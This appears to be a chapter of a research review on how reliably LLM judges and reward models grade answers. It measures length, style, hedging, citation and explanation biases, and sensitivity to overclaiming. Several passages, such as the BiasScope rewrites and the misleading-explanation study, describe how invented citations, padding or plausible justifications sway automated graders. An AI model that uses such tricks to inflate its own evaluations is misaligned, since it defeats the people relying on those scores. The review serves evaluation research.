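In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-bench. The judges ranged from GPT-4o to models released in early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers calculated the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 18 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. They conclude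 that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023. They limit this conclusion to the one set of instructions they used, and they switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in most models that have it.

Studies that edit length directly still find that verdicts change. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one written more clearly than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded one answer at a time with redundant phrases, and the judges had instructions to ignore length. The table shows the change in the padded answer's share of the verdicts, in percentage points.

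| Judge | Padding on the less clear answer | Padding on the clearer answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five judges from 2026 penalized them. The first column barely shows the penalty because the newer judges almost never chose the less clear answer even without padding, so padding could hardly lower that answer's share. Earlier tests usually padded only the weaker answer, which makes a judge that penalizes padding look unaffected by length.

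Marking down a repetitive answer is reasonable when the judge has to assess overall quality, as it did here. Both answers were also correct, so the result doesn't show that padding makes judges accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using reward models, which are trained to give answers a numerical score. The researchers lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems at least two- or threefold by adding explanation and context, and measured how often each model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one. With the longer solutions, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 83.7% for a model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, but fell from 81.2% to 56.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 84.9% to 71.0% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. The final answer was the same in both versions, so for these models the length of an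 explanation could determine whether a correct answer scored above a wrong one.

Ordinary chatbot models also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) lengthened answers without adding facts and found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. But GPT-4o reversed 36.6% of its verdicts after the length edits in HUB-J, a benchmark covered in the next section. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool tried on four judges and four benchmarks, also found that changes in verbosity could make judges fail.

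### Why the results disagree

The correlation between length and verdicts across natural pairs can differ from the effect of lengthening an answer. Suppose the longer answer contains useful detail in 50 of 100 pairs and only padding in the other 50. A judge that chooses the longer answer in 70% of the first group and 30% of the second will choose it in half of all pairs, so the correlation will be about zero. Yet adding detail or padding to an answer would often change the verdict. Conversely, if better models write longer answers, a judge unaffected by length will still choose the longer answer most of the time.

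The audit's result can't be explained by some judges preferring longer answers and others shorter ones, because each judge's own correlation was close to zero. Correlations this low are surprising given how well the judges agreed with people. Leaving out ties, 20 of the 21 judges matched the human votes more than 80% of the time, and surface features alone predict many of those votes. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and a judge agrees with them in 83. If its 17 disagreements have nothing to do with length, it will choose the longer answer about 57 times, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. To reach zero, it would have to choose the shorter answer in 13 or 14 of the 17 disagreements. One judge might do that, but it would be odd for all 21 to come so close to zero.

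The way the researchers coded the verdicts may explain this. They define the difference in length as the length of answer A minus that of answer B, but they don't say whether they reversed its sign when the answers swapped places. If a judge always picks the longer answer and the first answer is 100 words longer, the difference in the original order is +100 and the verdict is A. After the swap, the difference should be −100 and the verdict is B, so both orders show a preference for length. If the difference stays at +100, the second verdict cancels the first. Over all pairs, this judge would then show zero correlation between length difference and verdict.

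The size of the reported values fits this explanation. If verdicts had nothing to do with length, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, across 2,391 pairs ($1/\sqrt{2391}$), but all 21 values are at most about half that size. If the verdicts did cancel, only pairs on which a judge changed its choice with the order could contribute. These made up about 10% of the pairs for the 17 judges whose consistency the researchers measured, and chance would typically leave a correlation of about 0.006. This is not proof, partly because all the judges marked the same pairs, so their values are not independent. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check this explanation. Until then, the audit is weak evidence that judges have stopped responding to length.

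Soumik made a similar mistake at first, coding verdicts by whether the judge chose answer A or B instead of by which answer was longer. The longer answer was A in 34 of the 50 pairs. The corrected paper still says that every judge preferred the shorter answers, apparently a leftover from the first analysis, but its corrected figures show that three of the five judges preferred the longer ones.

Better evidence suggests that at least one strong judge has no general preference for length. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 chose the longer answer in 49.4% of 1,135 pairs of clearly unequal length from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be preferred. The preferred answer was the longer one in 49.9% of these pairs. GPT-6 was right 90.7% of the time when the rejected answer was less than half as long as the preferred one, and 91.7% of the time when the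 rejected answer was more than twice as long. Because this test directly counts which answer was longer, swapping the answers' positions can't cancel out a preference for length. But the balance of long and short preferred answers is a property of this benchmark, and judges can still favor length elsewhere.

In medicine, LLM judges still give longer answers better marks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question marked by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. On one set of medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. On medical conversations, the gain ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places, and rubric scores also rose. Longer medical answers may cover more of what a patient or doctor needs to know, so the judges may have been right to prefer them. The judges may also have given credit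 for added detail without checking whether it was true, which would produce the same association.

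## Experiments that change the form and keep the content

Researchers test other features of form much as they test length. They show a judge an answer, then show it a version with the same claims but a different layout, tone, level of confidence or set of citations. For example, "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is still true if it becomes a bullet point under a heading, begins with "I'm not certain, but", or ends with a reference to an invented textbook. The share of verdicts that change is the reversal rate, the opposite of invariance.

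If adding headings to an answer changes the verdict, the cause may be the headings or something else that changed with them. Some verdicts also change by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, but a judge comparing two different answers of similar quality may pick either. Running the judge twice on each unedited pair shows how often its verdict changes by chance.

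The main weakness of the design is that a rewrite may change more than the form. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may make an answer clearer or drop a step. More confident wording can change a claim from "may cause" to "causes". In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite research ideas in different styles, and two annotators compared 40 rewrites of each kind with the originals. The annotators thought that 97.5% of simple paraphrases kept the scientific substance and 95% kept the quality. For versions with added hype about vision, novelty and applications, the figures were 87.5% and 82.5%. A judge may have been right to change its score for the 17.5% of hyped versions that, according to the annotators, did not keep the original's quality.

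### Invented citations and emotional wording

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a testing system called CALM that makes such edits automatically. A judge picks the better of two answers, GPT-4o makes an edit, and the judge picks again. If $y_i$ is the first verdict on pair $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the verdict after the edit, the robustness rate is the share of the $N$ pairs on which the two match:

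$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

The researchers also ran each judge a second time on the unedited pairs to measure how often its verdicts stayed the same without an edit. The difference between this rate and the robustness rate is the effect of the edit.

CALM covers 12 biases, but only three of its edits change how an answer is presented, by making it longer, adding an invented citation or giving it an emotional tone. Most of the others leave the answer unchanged and alter its position, the judging method or the information around it, for example by adding a statement that 90% of people prefer that answer. One changes the answer's substance by introducing faulty logic.

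The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same. The citation test used 150 pairs from collections of user preferences, and the emotional wording test used 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, so each edit has its own baseline.

| Judge | Preference pairs, no edit | Invented citation | Factual pairs, no edit | Emotional wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 66.2 | 99.8 | 80.4 |
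| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 84.6 | 99.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 78.7 | 99.8 | 69.9 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 97.0 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 86.5 | 99.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4 | 77.9 | 99.4 | 65.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed about 15% of its verdicts when invented citations were added, but it changed nearly as many when nothing had been edited, so few of those changes can be attributed to the citations. ChatGPT changed its verdicts much more often than chance explains. Invented books and quotations had more effect than invented web addresses, and some judges gave the fake citation as a reason for their choice.

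Emotional wording had a larger effect than citations on every judge except ChatGPT, and it usually made judges less likely to choose the answer that contained it. The judges' accuracy tended to fall when the researchers added emotional wording to the better answer and to rise when they added it to the worse one. Fearful wording had the largest negative effect and cheerful wording the smallest. One sample answer says that 3.11 is "regrettably" greater than 3.8 and then laments the cruelty of reality. A judge asked to pick the better of two answers could reasonably dislike such wording in a mathematics solution, so the changed verdicts don't show that the judges misjudged correctness.

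### Hedged and confident wording

Developers want models to admit when they are unsure, but a judge that marks down hedging gives higher scores to models that don't. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judges do this, using 40 phrases that language models often use. Half express confidence, such as "very confidently", and half express doubt, such as "I'm not sure". GPT-4o added the phrases to 2,000 answers to factual questions, and human annotators marked the answers for correctness and corrected unnatural wording. Five models then judged each answer, given the reference answer. The table gives the results for the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had written, of which 844 were correct.

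| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Confident | Hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
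| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Llama-3-8B accepted nearly all of the correct answers when they were plain and fewer than half when they were hedged. GPT-4o changed its verdict on about a fifth of the correct answers when they were hedged. Both judges had the reference answer, so lack of knowledge can't explain this. They also rejected more of the wrong answers when those were hedged, so hedging made them stricter in general. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient with hedged answers, whether correct or wrong.

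Hedging made almost no difference when people marked the answers for correctness, even though a hedged answer arguably says less than a plain one because it doesn't fully commit to its claim. Nine people marked 100 of the answers, with three people for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on confident ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is small, but an effect as large as Llama-3-8B's would have been obvious.

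The judges also had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, this time without a reference. Hedging the correct answer reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. Confident phrases also counted against an answer, though less. Some of these phrases sound odd, as in "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", so the judges may have been penalizing the clumsy wording.

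A judge's preference for answers without hedges can reverse its ranking of two models. Llama-3-70B preferred the answers of the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons. That share fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

### Lists, jargon and professional tone

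CALM and the study of hedging test for biases that researchers already suspected. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) presents HUB-J, a method that draws its list of biases from cases in which judges and people disagree. The researchers look for features that judges favor in these cases. They then take cases in which the judge and people agreed, add one of the features to an answer, and count how often the judge changes its choice. Because the judge starts in agreement with people, every reversal moves it away from the human preference.

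EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (November 2026) reports the main figures. The researchers started from 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement in five public preference datasets and measured five features.

| Feature added to the answer | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
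| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o was more sensitive to lists than average, changing its choice in 39.4% of cases. The article's subheading gives 28.6% as the mean for all five features, but its text gives that figure for lists alone, and the five rates average 16%.

The two largest effects come from the features that are hardest to add without changing the substance. A "comprehensive" list may contain points that the original answer lacked, and an answer that focuses on implementation contains more information about how to do something. Professional tone, jargon and narrative structure are closer to pure form, and their rates are lower. The rates for jargon and narrative structure are no higher than the rate at which judges in CALM changed their verdicts by chance on unedited preference pairs (7.5% to 14.4%). These two features may therefore have had little effect, unless verdicts in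 HUB-J varied less by chance than those in CALM.

HUB-J collects only cases where judges and people disagree, so it can identify features that judges like more than people do, but it will miss biases they share. For example, if both reward a polished but wrong answer, the case never enters the collection.

The method also uses a regression to estimate how much each feature influences the judge, then removes that effect from the verdict, much as the AlpacaEval correction does for length. According to EconoTimes, this fixed about 31.8% of the shifts that bias had caused.

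Layout also had a strong effect in Soumik's tests, which compared answers in plain prose with answers in markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and bullet points. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the five judges' style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of markdown. Their position bias was at most 0.04.

### Searching for unlisted biases

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for biases that nobody has yet listed. The search starts with seven known biases and runs for up to four rounds.

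1. A stronger model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit a known bias. Its instructions are to keep the answer wrong.
2. The judge compares the pair and explains its choice. When it picks the worse answer, it has to justify its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more mistakes.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
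4. The teacher uses each new bias to rewrite the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

The search found 48 biases in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of seven open models, and 14 in Qwen3-8B. The biases included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source's exact wording. The rewrites raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

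These averages probably overstate the effect. The researchers kept any bias that raised the error rate, by however little, and then averaged the error rates of those biases on the same pairs. Some biases will have passed by luck, and the averages leave out those that failed. This matters most for the smallest model, whose original error rate of 48.6% was already close to chance.

Lai and colleagues used another model to check whether the rewriting had accidentally corrected the wrong answers. It classified the "wrong" answer as matching the correct one in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. The difference is too small to explain the rise in errors.

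Lai and colleagues also tested whether length explained the effect, using a more general benchmark. Rewriting raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it fell back to 27.9% when they cut the rewritten answers to about their original length. For Mistral-7B the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Most of the increase disappeared, but because some remained, they conclude that length is not the main cause. Cutting an answer short can also make it look worse, and when they padded wrong answers and then cut them back, error rates fell below the original level. The other biases therefore probably have a larger effect than the remaining increase suggests, but length clearly contributed a lot.

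The same team used ten of the biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. They made 6,200 rewritten pairs and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders. After people removed pairs whose answers were equivalent, 1,178 remained. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of them, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%. Because the pairs were chosen to be difficult, these figures compare judges but don't show how often a judge would be misled in ordinary use. The filter also didn't require Qwen3-32B to have judged the pair correctly before the rewrite, so some pairs may be difficult for reasons unrelated to form.

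### Programs that behave the same

Computer code allows a cleaner test, because a programmer can change its appearance without changing what it does. For example, these two Python functions return the same result for every input:

```python
def f(a):
    return sum(a) / len(a)

def calculate_mean(values):
    # Robust, well-tested implementation
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The comment in the longer version makes an unsupported claim about the code's quality. Both functions fail on an empty list, so a judge that detects the fault in one should detect it in the other. Researchers can confirm that two such programs are equivalent by comparing their instructions or running both, which is impossible with two versions of an essay.

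Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested several judges on programs that differed only in features that don't affect correctness, such as variable names, comments and formatting. They identified six kinds of potential bias and covered five programming languages. The judges assessed correctness without a reference program, and the superficial changes could raise or lower a program's score.

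### Research ideas in 15 styles

An LLM judge's scores may determine which research ideas get money and laboratory time when AI systems propose ideas faster than people can test them. Ji and colleagues created SciStyleBench from 600 papers at two leading machine learning conferences. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, produced 15 versions of each idea, including plain, wordy, overconfident and visionary ones. Six deliberately change the substance by removing support, adding a logical flaw or adding information, so only nine test form alone.

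The judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. To measure their sensitivity to style, Ji and colleagues compare the score of a styled version with those of a plain version and a simple paraphrase:

$$\text{SBI} = \text{mean of } \big|(J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{paraphrase}} - J_{\text{plain}})\big|$$

$J$ is the judge's score, and SBI stands for style bias index. The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average gap between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase. Since the index ignores the direction of the gap, it counts random variation as style bias, and a judge unaffected by style would still have an index above zero if its scores varied from run to run.

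Four general-purpose models had an average index of 0.566. Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.185, followed by feasibility at 0.702. Clarity depends partly on presentation, so a wordy or grandiose version may deserve a different clarity score. If the five scores count equally, leaving out clarity lowers the average to about 0.41. The change in feasibility is harder to defend, because visionary language doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out.

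Small changes in scores can affect which ideas a judge selects. The researchers ranked the 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the top of the plain list. About 4.6% of the top five changed, and 15.9% of the top 30. Every idea in a list had the same style, so a uniform bonus for that style would not have changed the order. Either style helped some ideas more than others, or random variation in the scores reordered ideas that were close together.

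A judge can also have a low index because its scores hardly respond to anything, including style. This happened in the study with OpenReviewer, a model trained to write scientific reviews. Its index was only 0.078 when it also received papers from the idea's field, but it never scored an idea with stronger substance above a weaker version of the same idea.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

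*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and an answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and added an explanation supporting it. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

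Adding an explanation doesn't change whether the final answer is correct, but it changes some content as well as the form. An explanation adds claims, and an explanation for a wrong answer usually adds false ones, though the judge can check them against the image. The table shows how a short, ordinary justification affected some of the 14 judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: no explanation | With explanation | Correct answers accepted: no explanation | With explanation |
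|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% | 32.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 61.5% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2% | 74.0% | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.3% | 72.9% | 39.3% | 76.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 57.6% | 70.3% | 76.7% | 87.4% |

Explanations made most judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the additional correct answers they accepted nearly made up for the additional wrong ones.

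To separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Let $H$ be the share of correct answers that a judge accepts and $F$ the share of wrong ones. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

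$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts answers more readily. Putting the average rates from the table into these formulas gives almost the same $d'$ without explanations (0.54) as with them (0.61), but $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. When the researchers calculated both figures for each judge separately, they also found a clear shift towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges and no clear change in the average $d'$.

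Hedging made judges stricter, and the same formulas show that it can also make them worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When GPT-4's answers were hedged, GPT-4o's $d'$ fell from about 2.4 to 1.8. On answers by another system, its $d'$ stayed at about 2.2.

Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques had about the same average effect on the judges as ordinary justifications. Generic text with no details about the image made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. So the judges were responding to what the explanation said about the answer, not just to the presence of an explanation.

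Lack of knowledge doesn't fully account for the effect. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. For many of the open models, the effect was much smaller on these questions than on the harder ones. In the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly responded to explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw explanations, although they did mislead it on a separate set of questions.

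### What a reversal proves

When a rewrite that preserves the content changes a verdict more often than chance, form has influenced the judge. How often this happens depends on the answers as well as the judge. Suppose a judge scores each answer and a list layout adds one point. Reformatting the weaker answer as a list will reverse the verdict only if the stronger answer led by less than one point. If the leads in a set of pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points, the list will reverse 25% of verdicts. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 20, it will reverse 5%, even though it still adds one point. A reversal rate of 28.6% in one collection of answers therefore doesn't predict the rate in another.

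Ye and colleagues suggest that biases had more effect on their preference pairs than on their factual pairs because the answers in the preference pairs were closer in quality. Their data can't confirm this, because they tested different edits on the two sets, and emotional wording changed many verdicts on the factual pairs. Form can also decide cases that aren't close. In the study by Cai and colleagues, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, and 10% when generic text was added instead.

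Stronger judges usually give form less weight. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured a bias towards padded answers of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of them.

A judge that responds to form may also respond to substance. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, judges became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones in 40 of 44 comparisons, so they had been using the images even when explanations swayed them. In the hedging study, GPT-4o still chose the correct answer 90.3% of the time when that answer was hedged and the wrong one sounded confident. Llama-3-8B did so only 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

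## Experiments that change the content and keep the form

Researchers test a judge's sensitivity to content by changing what an answer says while keeping its length, layout and tone nearly the same. For example, they might change "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" to "Water boils at 90°C at sea level". A judge that accepts both sentences has missed the error, even if headings and hedging don't affect its verdicts.

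This design depends on the edit making the answer worse by the criterion the judge has to apply. If a model told to insert an error makes a harmless change instead, the judge is right to keep its verdict, but the study will count the unchanged verdict as a miss.

### Early tests with inserted errors

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage its own answers in 22 ways, such as swapping one name for another, negating a fact, getting a sum wrong or using the wrong units. Students checked every damaged answer and kept only those that deserved a lower score. This left 1,884 damaged answers, plus 516 edited answers that deserved no penalty, many of them paraphrases.

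Five judges missed more than half of the errors on average. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo changed its score under four sets of instructions.

| Instructions to GPT-4 Turbo | Factual errors | Reasoning errors | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score | 33% | 78% | 17% |
| Explain, then score | 46% | 75% | 29% |
| Explain, then score with a rubric | 27% | 67% | 4% |
| The same, with a rubric for one quality, such as factual accuracy | 24% | 63% | 3% |

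Adding a rubric arguably helped the judge tell factual errors from harmless edits, although the judge detected fewer errors with it. Without the rubric, the judge detected 46% of factual errors but also changed its score after 29% of harmless edits, a gap of 17 points. With the rubric, it detected 27% of errors and changed its score after about 4% of harmless edits, a gap of 23 points. The rubrics allowed only three scores, which leaves little room to penalize a small error. Widening the scale to five scores helped slightly.

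Showing the judge the undamaged answer as a reference helped much more. GPT-4 Turbo then withheld full marks from 89% of answers with factual errors and 96% of those with reasoning errors, but also from 37% of those with harmless edits. Llama-3-70B gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but this was mostly due to strict grading, since it gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless edits.

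Judges sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation but left the score unchanged, as GPT-4 had done in Wu and Aji's study. This accounts for only a small share of the misses. Doddapaneni and colleagues had another model search the explanations for reported errors, and it found few that the scores did not already reflect.

### Invariance and sensitivity as probabilities

The 2024 study had already tested both harmful and harmless edits when Chen and colleagues wrote, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, that to their knowledge nobody had measured the sensitivity of judges. Their paper adds a formal definition, blind human labeling of the edits, and a comparison of judges at similar levels of invariance.

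Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on an item $x$, and let $T(x)$ be the item after an edit $T$. The set $T_I$ contains edits that leave the correct verdict the same, and $T_C$ contains edits that change it. Invariance $S$ and sensitivity $R$ are then:

$$S = \Pr_{T \in T_I}\big[J(x) = J(T(x))\big] \qquad\qquad R = \Pr_{T \in T_C}\big[J(x) \neq J(T(x))\big]$$

Both probabilities are averages over items and edits, so they describe a judge only on a particular collection. As defined, $R$ also counts a change in the wrong direction.

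| | High sensitivity | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **High invariance** | Valid: the verdict changes only when it should | Insensitive: the verdict is stable but misses changes that matter |
| **Low invariance** | Unstable: the verdict may change after almost any edit | Invalid: the verdict changes when it shouldn't and stays when it should change |

Suppose a judge keeps its verdict with probability $s$ after a harmless edit and changes it with probability $r$ after a harmful one. No edit is both harmless and harmful, so any value of $s$ can occur with any value of $r$. Averaging the two hides which one is low, since a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does would both score 0.5.

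For a single judge, though, both depend on the cutoff. If a judge scores answers out of 10, counting a one-point drop as a changed verdict will catch more errors than requiring a three-point drop, but it will also flag more harmless edits. A poor judge with a low cutoff can appear more sensitive than a good judge with a high one. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a graded score, applied their own cutoffs and compared the judges at settings where $S$ was at least 0.90.

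### Claims that go beyond the evidence

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Suppose that in a small trial, blood pressure fell in some patients over 60 who took a drug, but chance could explain the result.

| Version | Claim | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The drug may lower blood pressure in some adults over 60. | |
| Wider scope | The drug may lower blood pressure in all adults over 60. | Yes |
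| Hedge removed | The drug lowers blood pressure in some adults over 60. | Yes |
| More formal register | The medication may reduce blood pressure in some adults aged over 60. | No |

The second claim covers more people than the evidence does, which Chen and colleagues call a change of scope. The third covers the same people as the evidence but treats an uncertain effect as established, which they call a change of strength. They tested four kinds of scope change and three kinds of strength change.

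One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that they kept the facts the same and changed only the intended feature. Three people then labeled 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. They decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, and two labelers agreed 85% of the time on average. The researchers kept the 246 overclaims and 96 harmless edits for which a majority confirmed the intended effect. The judges came from different model families than the writer and the checker.

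An earlier version of the test shows why people had to decide whether an edit strengthened the claim. That version kept a strength edit only if the checking model also classified the claim as stronger, and the model rejected all 12 that had passed its other checks. Each time, its response acknowledged that the wording had changed but described the change as unimportant. This filter would have limited the test to edits that a model could already detect.

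The researchers also dropped padding and elaboration, two kinds of edit meant to be harmless, because of the human labels. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", added claims that weren't in the evidence. Even after the researchers removed such phrases, the annotators disagreed about whether extra detail changed the claim. The final test therefore has no length edits, and its invariance figure doesn't measure whether judges prefer long answers.

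The seven judges had an average $S$ of 0.945 and an average $R$ of 0.319. The table shows how often they changed their verdicts after each edit.

| Edit | Type | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighboring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Removal of the conditions under which the effect occurred | Strength | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
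| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removed hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reordered clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More formal register | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Changed formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

The judges responded to overclaiming nearly six times as often as to harmless edits, so they were not judging by form alone. But they missed about two thirds of the overclaims. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.561 and an $S$ of 0.917. The least sensitive judge, Llama 4 Scout, had an $R$ of 0.093 and an $S$ of 0.979, so it would have ranked above Haiku in a study that measured only invariance.

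Random variation can't explain much of Haiku's sensitivity, because at the same cutoff it changed only 8% of its verdicts after harmless edits, even though it gave an identical sentence the same score only 41% of the time.

On average, the judges detected 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven detected scope edits more often, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. Both types of edit changed sentence length by about the same amount, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues had predicted the gap, reasoning that removing a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is missing. However, the judges detected removed conditions, a type of strength edit, more often than two of the four types of scope edit. The researchers found that grouping the edits by whether they changed explicit words about scope or words of degree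 and certainty fits the results slightly better.

All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so these results don't show how well the strongest models would do. The test also covers overclaiming rather than factual error, so a judge that misses a dropped "may" could still reject a wrong dose. A coarse scale can also hide a change that a judge has detected. The scores from GLM-4.7-Flash clustered so heavily that the researchers could set only two useful cutoffs, which may partly explain its $R$ of 0.168. Any edits that the annotators misread would also lower the measured sensitivity.

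### Obvious errors and newer judges

Judges do far better when the error is blatant. One test set in CALM, a testing system by Ye and colleagues, replaces part of the better of two answers with flawed reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of small decision models as replacements for LLM judges, reports that Claude Haiku changed its verdict in 97% of these cases and Claude Opus in 93%. The small decision model Kev-4B also changed its verdict in 97% of them.

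Judges that could recognize bad reasoning were still swayed by tone. Another group of judges in the study detected 95% to 98% of the fallacies, but only 11% to 60% of their verdicts stayed the same when the better answer was given an emotional tone.

Errors are harder to find in the long record of an AI agent's actions. *Judge Reliability Harness* tested judges on 16 such records, which a model had edited so that the agent broke a rule. People corrected most of the edits. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. When the edits instead made the agent comply, Opus was right on 15 and Gemini on 12. *Judge Reliability Harness* interprets this as Opus missing subtle violations and Gemini reporting violations that aren't there, but a difference of three records is too small to establish either tendency.

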